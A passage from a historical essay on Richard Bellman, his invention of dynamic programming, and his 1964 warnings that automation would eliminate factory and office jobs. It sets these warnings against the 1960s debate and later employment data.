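# Richard Bellman's warnings about automation and thinking machines

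## Who Bellman was and what he wrote about automation

Richard Bellman (1920–1984) was an American mathematician best known for dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions when each decision changes the situation for the next. He developed it in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In 1964 he began writing short papers warning that automation would eliminate jobs faster than Americans expected, in offices as well as factories. In 1978 he published an introductory book on artificial intelligence, subtitled "Can Computers Think?"

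Bellman (1964), in *On the Explosion of Automation*, limited the word "automation" to a "strict sense of machines replacing humans", which excludes machines that only help a worker do more. Writers of the 1960s also used the word "cybernation" for automatic machines controlled by computers. Many of them saw cybernation as a break with the past. Chicago Booth's *Don't Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* describes their reasoning that earlier machines had added to muscle power, while the new ones would replace human intelligence.

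Technological unemployment occurs when machines replace workers faster than new jobs appear. John Maynard Keynes worried about it in 1930, as Akst recounts in *Automation Anxiety* (2013), though he expected it to be temporary. Its size depends partly on productivity, or output per hour of work. If productivity rises by 3 per cent and output stays the same, employers need about 3 per cent fewer hours. Bellman made his name in operations research, which uses mathematics to improve organisations' decisions and efficiency, for instance by working out how many spare parts a warehouse should hold.

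### Career

Bellman was a native of Brooklyn. He earned a bachelor's degree at Brooklyn College in 1941 and a master's at the University of Wisconsin in 1943. He spent two years of his army service in the Theoretical Physics Division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. He then went to Princeton, where, according to Golomb's National Academy of Engineering memorial, *Richard E. Bellman*, he completed the work for his doctorate in three months.

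Bellman first worked at RAND in the summer of 1948, the year he left Princeton for Stanford. INFORMS, the American professional society for operations research, and the economist Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, date his full-time post at RAND to 1952; Golomb gives 1953. To take it, he gave up a tenured position and the number theory he had wanted to do since he was sixteen. He explains the choice in a passage of his autobiography that Dreyfus reprints in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. Bellman thought he could be either a traditional intellectual or a modern one who used his research on the problems of contemporary society, and he chose the second, knowing it was risky.

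In 1965 Bellman left RAND for the University of Southern California, where he became professor of mathematics, electrical engineering and medicine. The unusual combination seems to have met little resistance. In the autobiography excerpts in Yu (2024), *Eye of the Hurricane*, Bellman recalls that the medical dean, Roger Egeberg, laughed when someone asked whether any committees had to approve it. Bellman's research there turned increasingly to medicine and biology. His student Christine Shoemaker told INFORMS that he also won a grant to teach computer science to high-school students in disadvantaged areas.

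Golomb credits Bellman with more than six hundred research papers and about forty books. In 1979 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers gave him its Medal of Honor for inventing dynamic programming.

### How dynamic programming works

The "programming" in "dynamic programming" means planning, not writing computer code. In passages that Dreyfus reprints, Bellman says he picked the name in the autumn of 1950 to hide mathematics from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". Wilson didn't take office until January 1953, so the story cannot be quite right.

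Bellman (1954) set out the general problem in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, an address to the American Mathematical Society. A few numbers, called the state, describe a system at any moment. At certain times somebody must make a decision that changes the state, and the aim is to make the final result as good as possible. Bellman called a sequence of decisions a policy. Listing every policy and comparing the results to find the best one becomes unmanageable even with a moderate number of stages and choices at each stage.

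A small example shows how he got round this. A driver wants the quickest route from town S to town T. The journey has three stages: first to A or B, then to C or D, then to T.

| Stage | Roads and driving times in hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | S to A: 2; S to B: 3 |
| 2 | A to C: 7; A to D: 6; B to C: 2; B to D: 5 |
| 3 | C to T: 4; D to T: 2 |

The calculation starts at the end.

1. From C the driver still needs 4 hours, and from D 2 hours.
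2. From A, the way through C takes 7 + 4 = 11 hours and the way through D takes 6 + 2 = 8. So at A the driver should turn towards D, with 8 hours to go.
3. From B, the way through C takes 2 + 4 = 6 hours and the way through D takes 5 + 2 = 7. So at B the driver should turn towards C, with 6 hours to go.
4. From S, the way through A takes 2 + 8 = 10 hours and the way through B takes 3 + 6 = 9. The best route is S–B–C–T, in 9 hours.

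A driver who took the shortest road at every junction would go through A and D and need 10 hours. Working backwards avoids that mistake because the time counted for each choice includes the rest of the trip. It also saves work. Once the calculation has shown that D is the better turning from A, every route that goes from A to C can be ignored. Bellman called the reasoning behind this the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of a best policy must be the best ones from the resulting state.

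The backward calculation saves little work when there are only four possible routes. But if there are ten columns of ten towns each between S and T, with a road from every town to each town in the next column, there are ten billion routes, and the backward calculation needs only 910 additions and somewhat fewer comparisons.

Bellman had treated the general problem, with any number of cities and any pattern of roads, in *On a routing problem* (1956). By his account the question reached him on a postcard from the mathematician Joel Franklin, whose plane had changed course to avoid turbulence. Bellman and Kalaba (1958), in *On k-th Best Policies*, put the answer in one line. Let t(i, j) be the time from point i to point j, and u(i) the shortest possible time from i to the destination N. Then

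u(i) = the smallest value of t(i, j) + u(j) over all points j other than i, with u(N) = 0.

If the roads form loops, there is no last stage to start from, because each u depends on others. The solution is to start with the time of the direct road from each point to N, where one exists, and apply the formula repeatedly. The times fall each round and reach their final values after at most N − 2 rounds. Bellman and Kalaba noted that the procedure needs only additions, comparisons and a small memory, so people could do it by hand or leave it to a machine. They also pointed out that the points can represent things other than places, such as the possible states of a piece of equipment. If t is then the energy needed to change one state into another, the same formula gives instructions for automatic control.

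The calculation gives an instruction for every town, including A, which is not on the best route. Bellman later recalled being surprised that a solution could be "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do". Once such a rule exists, a computer that receives the current state can issue the next order with no human judgement at that point. People have already used their judgement in choosing what to measure and what to aim for.

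The method can also handle chance. In one of Bellman's examples, the owner of two gold mines has a single digging machine, which may break down for good each time it is used. For each mine, the owner multiplies the probability that the machine survives by the gold it would then bring up, and divides by the probability that it breaks. The owner should send the machine to the mine with the larger result, even if the other mine is expected to yield more gold on the next dig. The problem had a military origin. Bellman traced the equation to "multi-strike analysis", and Klein places Bellman's early work in the Air Force's planning for nuclear war, including the allocation of scarce fissionable material among bombs.

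Bellman considered civilian uses from the start. His 1954 address mentions production lines, the replacement of factory machinery, the scheduling of patients at a clinic, department store purchasing and stock, and the training of skilled and unskilled labour. Managers and clerks made these decisions every day, so his specialist work gave him reason to think that automation would extend beyond manual work.

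He did not believe that the mathematics could be used to run a society. In the autobiography he explained that nobody knew how to describe social systems adequately, predict the consequences of decisions in them, or even state the objectives precisely. He was not an economist either. He admitted that it had come as "quite a shock" to learn the elementary fact that the best use of resources depends on how much is left and for how long. His authority on automation came from knowing how to mechanise a decision, and he had no special expertise in what would happen afterwards in the labour market.

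### The United States in 1963 and 1964

When Bellman took up the subject, the American economy was growing fast, but millions of people were out of work. Johnson (1964), in *Annual Message to the Congress*, delivered on 20 January, reported that output had risen by 16 per cent in real terms since early 1961 and that civilian employment had passed 70 million for the first time. Yet 5½ per cent of the labour force, about four million people, had no job. President Johnson estimated that the country needed some two million new jobs a year to offset rising output per worker, and more than another million for new jobseekers.

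His main remedy was an $11 billion tax cut to raise demand. For automation, he proposed retraining and a high-level commission to study how the country could gain the benefits while limiting the harm to people. Congress approved the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, six months after Bellman's first papers on the subject. The commission delivered its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966.

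Computers had become common enough to be blamed. The economist Ben Seligman wrote in the magazine Commentary in 1964 that the United States had 20,000 computers in use by 1963 and would add another 5,000 by 1965. He also reported that productivity had grown by 2 per cent a year between 1909 and 1947, by about 3 per cent between 1947 and 1960, and by 3.6 per cent from 1960 to 1963. At the latest rate, with 60 million private-sector workers, the economy needed 2.1 million new jobs each year to keep unemployment from rising, which was close to Johnson's own estimate.

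Seligman cited a government estimate that technology had eliminated over a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. Total nonfarm employment, however, grew by 4.3 million between 1957 and 1963, though Seligman objected that government hiring and contracts accounted for nearly two-thirds of the growth.

The President's first annual manpower report added to the unease. According to Time, it warned that unemployment would reach 7 per cent by 1967 if existing trends continued. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, a *Fortune* article, Burck (1964) counted mass unemployment among people's three main fears about the computer, but thought this fear was mistaken. Bellman had already left RAND when Harrison (1966), in *Bibliography on Automation and Technological Change and Studies of the Future*, listed about 800 works in connection with two RAND projects, one of them on automation.

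### The texts

Automation was a sideline for Bellman. According to INFORMS's *Richard Bellman at RAND*, he wrote more than 300 RAND documents between 1948 and 1967, on subjects ranging from dynamic programming and game theory to biology. His writings on automation and thinking machines consist of four RAND papers and a book, and the evidence for their contents is stronger for some than for others.

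- *On the Explosion of Automation* (P-2865, February 1964) is a five-page essay on why automation would speed up. It is known in full. Bellman gave no employment statistics in it and cited no other work.
- *Bigger Computers and Better Mathematicians* (1964) (P-2863, also February) is an essay on what mathematicians need from computers, which Bellman intended for the computing magazine *Datamation*. It is known in full. All four of its references are to his own work, three of them with co-authors.
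- *Science, Technology and the Automation Explosion* (1964) (P-2908) is known only from a three-sentence abstract on RAND's website. The abstract refers to Bellman as "the author", so the wording is probably not his.
- *Automation, Jobs and the Golden Rule* (1965) (P-3159) is known only from a library catalogue entry with its title, author and year. What Bellman meant by the golden rule cannot be inferred from that.
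- *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence: Can Computers Think?* (1978) is a book of 146 pages from the San Francisco publisher Boyd & Fraser. It is known from catalogue entries and from short quotations in later works.

The letter P marks a RAND paper, which carried less weight than a RAND report. According to RAND's page for *On the explosion of automation*, staff usually prepared such papers in their own time, and the series did not require rigorous peer review. A footnote on both February 1964 papers says that the views are the author's alone and that RAND reproduced papers as a courtesy to its staff. The two papers are therefore good evidence of what Bellman thought, but not evidence of what RAND advised its sponsors.

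Bellman wrote about his RAND years in his autobiography, *Eye of the Hurricane*, which he finished shortly before he died in 1984. He wrote it about two decades after the automation papers, and the problem with the Wilson story is a reason to prefer the papers wherever they overlap with the autobiography.

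## Why Bellman expected automation to speed up, and what he proposed

At the start of *On the Explosion of Automation*, Bellman rejected two reassuring views. One was that everything would work out after temporary readjustments, which, he remarked, others would have to make. The other was a forecast that extended the trends in economic indices smoothly into the future. Bellman thought too many new forces were at work for past trends to be any guide. He admitted that this left very little anyone could say for certain, but argued that if serious harm was probable, society had good reason to take preventive measures now.

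People can follow this rule without knowing what will happen. If a training programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion of damage in the event of mass unemployment, it is worth its cost when the chance of mass unemployment is greater than one in five. Even someone who expects things to turn out well may therefore support it. Bellman gave no such figures. He wrote only that the probability of serious consequences was high, and he spent most of the paper explaining why. He did not discuss what prevention would cost, so we cannot use his rule alone to decide which measures are worth taking.

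### Better computers

Bellman thought automation would go ahead even without computers, but computers would speed it up. The best machine a company could readily buy in 1964 came from only fifteen years of industrial research. He thought computers still had much room to improve, and on a scale from the Wright brothers' plane to the modern jet, he put the current computer at about the DC-3, a propeller airliner of the 1930s. Manufacturers could already build computers at least one generation better, he wrote, and were designing the generation after that. He expected still more advanced machines in ten to twenty years, between 1974 and 1984.

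Bellman did not define a generation by speed, memory or price, so the comparison is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. It is also a kind of extrapolation, which he had just called meaningless, though he objected mainly to predicting future computer use from use over the past ten years. He argued that many business and industrial procedures remained unautomated only because computers were too small or slow, or because mathematicians and engineers did not use them well enough, and that larger and faster machines would overcome both problems.

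In dynamic programming, size can be the only obstacle to solving a problem. If a warehouse can hold up to 99 units of a spare part, the computer needs a table with 100 entries, giving the best order for each stock level from 0 to 99. If the manager must order three such parts together because they share a budget, the table needs an entry for every combination of stock levels, or 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 entries. A computer with room for 10,000 entries can handle two parts but not three. With a hundred times the memory, it could handle three using the same method. The company could not predict this sudden change from its past use of computers.

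Bellman offered little evidence of his own on this point. He wrote that anyone in computing could tell stories of predictions from ten years earlier that had embarrassingly underestimated the need for computers, but he gave no examples.

### Office work

Bellman thought automation threatened office workers as well as factory workers, although he said much of the middle class believed only factory workers were at risk. He argued that a good deal of office work consisted of "paper shuffling" and "low-level decision making". Computers could store, process and retrieve the information, and with modern mathematical theories they could also make the decisions, faster and more accurately than people did.

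As a simple example, a clerk who orders spare parts checks how many are left and fills in an order if the number has fallen below a certain level. A computer can keep the count, and dynamic programming can find the best reorder level and quantity. The clerk then handles only the unusual cases. Bellman did not use this example in the paper, but purchasing and stock were among the uses he had suggested for dynamic programming ten years earlier.

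Bellman concluded that automation would reach "far higher up the white collar scale than people would like to think", but he did not say how high or which occupations he meant. He added that this would make unemployment and retraining harder to deal with, but did not explain why. One likely reason is that displaced factory workers could no longer count on finding office jobs, and office workers would need new occupations too.

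Bellman's research is good evidence that machines could make routine decisions, but weaker evidence that office jobs would disappear, because an employer can use the time saved to handle more business instead of cutting staff. The socialist writer Harrington (1965) writes in *The Statues of Daedalus* that Bell Telephone increased its volume by 50 per cent during the 1950s with only 10 per cent more workers, which is about 36 per cent more volume per worker.

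Other writers also expected machines to take over office work. In a 1965 essay that Akst quotes, the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technology now threatened the office worker's special skills. His list of these skills began with sorting and filing and ended with "okaying", which is close to what Bellman meant by low-level decisions.

### The people who automate

The number of people who knew how to automate work was also growing. Bellman recalled that ten years earlier it had been hard to find anyone with experience of big computers, and universities offered few courses. Now thousands of people could use computers to automate work, including engineers, business administrators, and mathematicians and physicists with doctorates who were looking for a way to be useful to industry. He counted operations research among the fields whose experts made a living by finding ways to eliminate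 other people's jobs.

Many small consulting firms had depended on military contracts. Bellman wrote that these firms were turning to the civilian economy as the contracts ended. He also thought that automation had become fashionable, and that an organisation would seem old-fashioned if it did not automate.

This part of the argument is closest to his experience, since he had spent more than a decade at RAND among such specialists. He gave round figures without a source, but he was well placed to see that the profession was growing. His point about military contracts was weaker, as the United States sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965 and military spending soon rose again. The effect of fashion is also uncertain, because a company that buys a computer to look modern may not save any labour with it.

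### Job losses without computers

Bellman felt the situation would be just as serious without computers. Ordinary improvements in technology had already left some workers with little to do, but employers kept them on, a practice known as featherbedding. One of his examples was the railway fireman, who had once tended the boiler fire on steam locomotives and now rode on diesel locomotives, which had no such fire. Bellman believed the same thing was happening, with less publicity, in a hundred other industries and occupations.

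He also expected better products to remove jobs. He mentioned miniaturisation, printed circuits, light bulbs that never burn out, tennis balls good for thirty sets, nylon stockings that last for years and razor blades that last ten times as long. If a blade lasts ten times as long, people need only a tenth as many blades, and the factory needs fewer workers. He wrote that American industry had managed to hold back some of these improvements, but that foreign competitors would not let it do so indefinitely.

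Bellman named no company that had held back a better product. He also did not consider what customers would do with the money they saved. If they spend it on other things, somebody has to produce those things. One of his examples, the everlasting light bulb, may also have threatened few jobs. Harrington reported that just fourteen operators tended the glass-blowing machines that made 90 per cent of the country's glass bulbs.

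Finally, Bellman thought many existing jobs were left over from the Second World War or the defence industry that followed it, when employers had paid little attention to cost. Now that employers were watching costs, he expected standard efficiency methods to remove a "sizable proportion" of jobs, even without computers or new processes, though he did not estimate the proportion. If he was right, the effect would still be temporary, ending once employers had cut the unnecessary jobs.

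Longer-lasting products and efficiency drives are not automation in Bellman's "strict sense", because no machine takes over the worker's task. They support his warning about unemployment more than his forecast that automation would speed up.

### "An acceleration of acceleration"

Bellman concluded that all these effects together would produce "an acceleration of acceleration", meaning that machines would replace more workers each year than the year before, and that this yearly increase would itself keep growing.

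The number of jobs eliminated each year rises by a growing amount if two steadily growing causes multiply each other, but not if their effects only add up. Suppose that better computers eliminate 1,000 more jobs each year than the year before, and that a growing number of specialists does the same. The yearly total then rises by 2,000 every year. In the following invented example, the causes multiply instead, because the number of specialists rises steadily and better computers steadily raise the number of jobs that each specialist can eliminate.

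| Year | Specialists | Jobs each eliminates in the year | Total jobs eliminated in the year | Increase over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | – |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 300 | 30 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 40 | 16,000 | 7,000 |

Bellman wrote of "adding" the effects of better computers and more specialists and gave no calculation, but it is plausible that the effects would multiply each other. This growth could not last forever, since the number of jobs is limited and specialists would probably automate the easiest ones first.

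Bellman could have cited the recent rise in productivity growth as support, but the highest rate covered only three years. The sociologist Daniel Bell also soon disputed, in The New York Review of Books, that technology was the main cause of the rise.

Bellman's final forecast was that many industries that had employed large numbers of people would stop doing so. This had already begun. Harrington reported that goods-producing industries other than farming added 250,000 jobs a year between 1947 and 1957, then lost 300,000 in all between 1957 and 1963, although their output rose substantially in that second period. These numbers fit Bellman's forecast but do not show how much of the change was due to machines and how much to weak demand, which many economists blamed.

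### Retraining and personal services

Bellman proposed training and retraining people for other occupations, particularly those involving "personal services of one human being for another". He gave no examples of these occupations and did not explain why they would not be automated. He had "every confidence" that society could manage the transition if it devoted time and thought to it, but he did not believe that the process would take care of itself.

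Employment was already moving in this direction. According to Harrington, public payrolls were growing by about 300,000 jobs a year, mainly because schools were hiring teachers for the children of the post-war baby boom. Hospitals, private schools, colleges, welfare organisations and hotels were adding another 250,000. Harrington called much of this work "the human care of human beings". But the demand for teachers depended on the number of children and on how much taxpayers would spend, and retraining people does not create jobs for them.

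The physicist George Thomson had made a related suggestion in 1955. In a passage that Akst quotes, he wrote that there were plenty of jobs in which kindness and patience mattered more than brains, such as looking after old people, and that "a rich state could well subsidise such work".

In *Science, Technology and the Automation Explosion*, Bellman seems to have widened the range of occupations he expected automation to affect. The abstract mentions "certain professional services" as well as personal ones, but doesn't name the professions. It describes the jobs that automation takes over as routine, which is compatible with the forecast that automation would reach far up the white-collar scale, because even senior office workers may do routine work. The abstract also repeats the call to face the problem now.

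RAND's abstract of Bellman's *On the Explosion of Automation* mentions neither office workers nor personal services, which are two of the paper's most important points, so it is unsafe to conclude much from what the abstract omits. The title of *Automation, Jobs and the Golden Rule* shows that Bellman was still concerned with automation and employment in 1965, but not whether he had changed his proposals.

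### What he left open

Retraining was already federal policy when Bellman recommended it. The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 gave unemployed heads of families an allowance for up to 52 weeks of training. Congress had hoped to retrain 400,000 workers in three years. Commentary's *Automation and the State* reported that 65,000 unemployed people had enrolled but only 27,500 received training in 1963, and that 17,000 of them put it to use. Those trained were less than 1 per cent of the unemployed.

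The choice of courses was also a problem. Stenography, typing, car repair, nursing and welding made up half the programme. Nursing fitted Bellman's advice, but stenography and typing prepared people for office work, where he expected automation to spread. More than a quarter of the unemployed were over 45, but only a tenth of the places went to people of that age. Seligman, who wrote the Commentary article, thought that most of the unemployed could not fill the available jobs even after ten years of training. Bellman did not discuss whether people who lost their jobs would be able to do the new ones, or would want to.

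Prevention also requires advance notice. The federal employment service had set up an "early warning system" in 1962 to identify workers at risk from new technology or mass lay-offs, but some employers were unwilling to reveal their plans. In December 1963, two months before Bellman's paper, the car maker Studebaker gave one week's notice that it was closing its operations in South Bend, Indiana. Commentary reported that 7,000 people lost their jobs, more than 7 per cent of the city's workforce. Seligman suggested lower unemployment insurance rates for companies that registered their vacancies, and he pointed to Sweden, where the government gave redundant workers travel subsidies and allowances to move to towns with jobs. Bellman asked for time and thought but proposed nothing this specific.

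Bellman did not say who should pay for the training, or what people should live on if they could not find work afterwards. On the second question, the economist Theobald (1964), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, considered the goal of a job for everybody obsolete and wanted a constitutional right to an income. Bellman's remedy depends on there being enough work in other occupations, so it would fail if Theobald was right.

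Bellman did not estimate how many jobs would disappear. Much bolder writers did. Theobald cited unnamed authorities who thought that conventional work might need only 10 per cent of the labour force, or even 2 per cent, and Time's *The Cybernated Generation* attributed the 2 per cent figure to "radical prophets", also unnamed. The only period Bellman gave was ten to twenty years for the arrival of much more advanced computers, and he did not say how soon after that the jobs would disappear.

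## Who disagreed with Bellman, and what happened to jobs

Bellman's position lay between two others. Some writers thought retraining could not solve the problem because machines would soon leave much of the population without paid work. Many economists thought automation would not cause lasting unemployment as long as people and governments bought enough of what the economy could produce.

### The Triple Revolution

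In March 1964, a month after Bellman's first papers on automation, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Johnson a memorandum on cybernation, nuclear weapons and the movement for human rights. Theobald, Seligman, Harrington, Heilbroner and the chemist Linus Pauling signed it.

The committee argued that most people can buy goods only because they earn a wage. When machines take over production, companies can produce more while paying fewer people. Those who lose their jobs live on small benefits and buy little, so companies produce less than they could and other workers lose their jobs too. The committee concluded that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, and wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

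Its best evidence concerned hidden unemployment. The official count of four million left out people who had stopped looking for work because they expected to find none. The committee estimated that more than eight million jobless people wanted work, but did not explain how it reached that number. It also calculated that military and space spending directly supported six to eight million jobs, which the country could lose if it disarmed.

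The committee wanted to encourage cybernation. For the transition, it proposed training 100,000 more teachers a year, building cheap housing, and spending at least $2 billion a year on public works. It estimated that $2 billion would create 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, at most 5 per cent of the jobs it thought were needed. Like Bellman, it expected people to turn to activities that involve other people, such as teaching. Bellman expected these to be jobs, but the committee wanted people to have an income whether or not they had a job.

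### Brozen and Bell

Yale Brozen, an economist at the University of Chicago, took the opposite view in a May 1965 lecture reprinted by Chicago Booth. He distinguished displacement, which is losing a particular job, from unemployment, which is being unable to find another. He estimated that the economy had destroyed more than 50 million jobs in ten years but created nearly 60 million, raising the total number of jobs from 63 million to 71 million.

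Brozen also cited a Department of Labor study of large firms that had introduced computers. Total employment in 17 offices rose by an average of 7 per cent between 1953 and 1957, though it fell in four of them. The department thought that computers had probably slowed the growth of office employment, a milder effect than the one Bellman feared. But the study covered only four years, and the computers were early models.

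Brozen blamed unemployment among unskilled and young workers on the minimum wage, which had risen from 29 per cent of average factory earnings in 1949 to 51 per cent in 1963. He also credited technology with creating 20 million jobs in a decade, on the grounds that there could have been 91 million jobs if wages had risen more slowly. This calculation is hard to believe because the entire labour force in 1964 was only about 74 million.

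Daniel Bell criticised the Triple Revolution committee in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He considered unemployment a serious problem but denied that automation had caused it. One of his examples was the federal government, which had automated much of its data processing. A survey of ten agencies with 1,325,000 employees found that computers had displaced 1,628 people in three years. The agencies moved 77 per cent of them to other work at the same level, and no more than 2 per cent, or about thirty people, lost their jobs.

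Bell acknowledged that this went smoothly because the government was expanding. In printing, where computers were replacing typesetting machines, a whole craft was in danger of disappearing. His example suggests that automation is less harmful in a growing organisation, but it does not suggest that office workers are safe everywhere.

In a further exchange in The New York Review of Books that November, Bell drew on *The Shape of Automation* by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. Simon believed computers could become thinking machines but did not expect mass unemployment. If a computer were a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation, he expected that employers would use relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, because the computer's advantage would be greater in arithmetic. So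 a person could agree with Bellman that computers would make office decisions and still reject his conclusion about jobs. But Simon's reasoning does not guarantee that the remaining work will pay well.

### Was change speeding up?

All sides used productivity to measure the pace of change. The Triple Revolution committee saw the latest rise in productivity growth, to about 3.6 per cent a year between 1960 and 1963, as the first visible sign of the cybernation revolution.

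Bell replied that most of the post-war improvement had come from farming. Many farm workers had little to do, and when they left for factory jobs, output per remaining worker rose without any automation. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published figures that support him.

| Part of the private economy | Yearly productivity growth before 1947 | Yearly productivity growth after 1947 |
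|---|---|---|
| Whole private economy | 2% | 3.2% |
| Excluding farming | 2% | 2.5% |
| Manufacturing | not given | 2.6% |
| Farming | not given | 5.7% |

Productivity growth outside farming had risen by only half a percentage point. The rate of 3.6 per cent covered three years of recovery from a recession, when companies can often raise output before they hire. The economist Leon Keyserling still thought the recent high rates would persist or rise, but productivity grew more slowly between 1973 and the mid-1990s than in the first decades after the war. The slowdown is evidence against Bellman's "acceleration of acceleration", at least as a description of the whole economy.

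The social scientist Donald Michael, whose writings on cybernation Bell had attacked, responded in The New York Review of Books by pointing out that a national average can conceal large changes in a few industries. He argued that companies had spent ten years learning to use computers and very few yet used them well, so nobody should expect much effect on national statistics. This is a good objection to using Bell's figures as a forecast. They are evidence that computers had not transformed the economy by 1965, but Bellman had written mainly about what larger and faster machines would do later.

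Bell also cited a forecast from a Department of Labor study of 36 large industries, according to which 16 were unlikely to use computers in the next ten years and six would use them only in offices. Michael answered that no model could predict how quickly an industry would adopt computers. Bellman had made much the same point when he warned against judging the future use of computers by the past.

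The commission found some evidence of faster innovation. In a sample of 20 major inventions, the average time from discovery to commercial product fell from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after the Second World War. The sample was small, and as Bell noted, people tend to forget inventions that were slow to succeed, such as atomic power. The commission concluded that change had sped up, but that no sharp break had occurred or was likely in the next decade.

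### Would demand keep pace?

Seligman's estimate in Commentary that the economy needed 2.1 million new jobs a year assumes that output stays the same. If each of 60 million workers produces 3.6 per cent more, employers need only 60 ÷ 1.036 = 57.9 million to produce the same output, which is 2.1 million fewer.

If output grows and working hours stay the same, the formula becomes

workers needed = 60 million × (1 + output growth) ÷ (1 + productivity growth).

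With productivity growth of 3.6 per cent, the results after one year are as follows.

| Output growth | Workers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.9 million | −2.1 million |
| 2% | 59.1 million | −0.9 million |
| 3.6% | 60.0 million | 0 |
| 5% | 60.8 million | +0.8 million |

If the labour force is growing, output has to grow faster than productivity to keep unemployment from rising. Seligman wanted another 1.5 million jobs a year for young people, which would require output growth of about 6.2 per cent. Growth averaged 4.6 per cent between 1960 and 1965, so unemployment should have risen, but it fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent.

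Seligman had set the target too high. He used an unusually high rate of productivity growth and counted only private jobs, although governments were hiring many of the new workers. For the coming years, the commission expected productivity to grow by 2.8 per cent a year in the whole economy and the labour force by 1.9 per cent, while average working hours fell slightly. With 0.4 points subtracted for shorter hours, output would need to grow by 2.8 + 1.9 − 0.4 = 4.3 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady.

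Even this target would be hard to meet. The commission admitted that the American economy had seldom grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year for long, so governments would have to raise demand by cutting taxes or spending more. Seligman doubted that this would help displaced miners and car workers, whose skills employers no longer wanted. The Triple Revolution committee thought demand would fall short as long as people depended on jobs for their income. But the guaranteed income it proposed would also let poor people buy more, which might lead employers to hire more workers and so preserve some of the jobs that the committee expected to disappear.

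Writing in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, a reviewer of the commission's report raised a deeper problem by comparing workers with horses. The number of horses in the United States rose until 1910, to about twenty million. An expert in 1907 could have extended the trend and predicted secure employment for them. Then cars, lorries and tractors replaced horses while the economy continued to grow. No increase in government spending would have saved their jobs, because machines did the same work more cheaply.

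The reviewer argued that if this happened to people, the main question would be how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines. Unlike horses, people can vote for a share of the income and learn new occupations. Bellman's proposal depends on people learning new occupations, so it works only if there are some, such as personal services, in which machines do not replace them.

### Was planning needed?

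The commission included Bell, the economist Robert Solow, union leaders and Thomas Watson of the computer maker IBM. It concluded in its 1966 report that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It argued that technology could determine which workers lost their jobs, but total demand determined how many people were unemployed and for how long. Output had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year between 1953 and 1960. The commission estimated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising.

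The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers hire the most attractive workers first and the others only when they need more people. Events in 1965 fitted this description. As demand rose, unemployment among workers with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent, while among college graduates it hardly changed. This is evidence against Seligman's belief that most of the unemployed could not fill the available jobs even after long training. It also casts doubt on Brozen's emphasis on the minimum wage, since unskilled workers found jobs although it was not cut.

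The commission still wanted the government to do a great deal. It proposed 500,000 public service jobs initially, at a cost of about $2 billion, for people who could not find other work. It asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which would pay families whose income fell below a certain level. It also recommended fourteen years of free education, a national computer system to match workers with vacancies, and help for families who needed to move. These proposals went much further than Bellman's call for retraining. They overlapped with the Triple Revolution committee's demand for a guaranteed income, although the commission expected nearly everyone to keep earning a living.

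Members of the commission disagreed about planning. Bell and four others wanted national economic planning based on voluntary cooperation, as in several Western European countries. Philip Sporn, an electricity executive, thought even a permanent body that would only discuss national goals was incompatible with a free society. The Triple Revolution committee wanted public planning agencies at every level of government. Bell shared the committee's interest in planning but rejected its account of automation. A person could favour planning simply to improve schools, housing and health care. Bellman believed that society had to prepare for automation, but he did not say whether this required a national plan.

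### Employment after 1964

The unemployment that Bellman feared did not appear in the following years. The rate was 5.1 per cent when Congress created the commission in August 1964 and 4 per cent when the commission finished its report. It averaged less than 4 per cent in every year from 1966 to 1969. In its manpower report, the government had warned of 7 per cent by 1967.

The Vietnam War helped, because the armed forces took in young men and military orders raised demand. Michael had asked whether the United States could have full employment without a war. Bell answered that West Germany, France, Japan and several other countries had managed it for ten years. The war may explain part of the American recovery, but these countries' experience suggests that automation did not make high unemployment inevitable.

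Brozen (1966), in *Automation*, mocked the repeated warnings. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1949 that automation could bring "a decade or more of ruin and despair", and Brozen remarked that the ruin seemed to have been postponed by at least 17 years. The complaint is fair against anyone who keeps postponing a forecast. Bellman was harder to refute because he gave no date for the job losses, but that also made his forecast less useful.

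Bellman's forecast of where people would work was more accurate. He expected many industries that had provided large numbers of jobs to lose importance, and they did. According to *American Labor in the 20th Century*, mining, manufacturing and construction fell from 31 per cent of workers in 1900 to 19 per cent in 1999, while service industries rose from 31 to 78 per cent. But the change had begun long before computers, and by the commission's count services already provided 59 per cent of jobs in 1964. Bellman was right that an existing trend would continue, which does not prove he was right about its cause.

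"Services" is also a much broader category than the personal services Bellman had in mind, since it includes banks, shops and transport. Health care fits his description better. Its share of employment rose from 1.2 per cent in 1910 to 7 per cent in 2000, partly because medicine could treat more conditions and insurance helped people pay. But household servants, who also provided personal services, became far less common.

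### Office work

Bellman's forecast about offices looked wrong at first. The commission published a government projection that clerical employment would rise from 10.7 million in 1964 to 14.6 million in 1975. The 1970 census already counted more than 14 million clerical workers, almost 18 per cent of all workers. Hunt and Hunt observed in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* that clerical jobs were still the largest occupational group in the 1980s.

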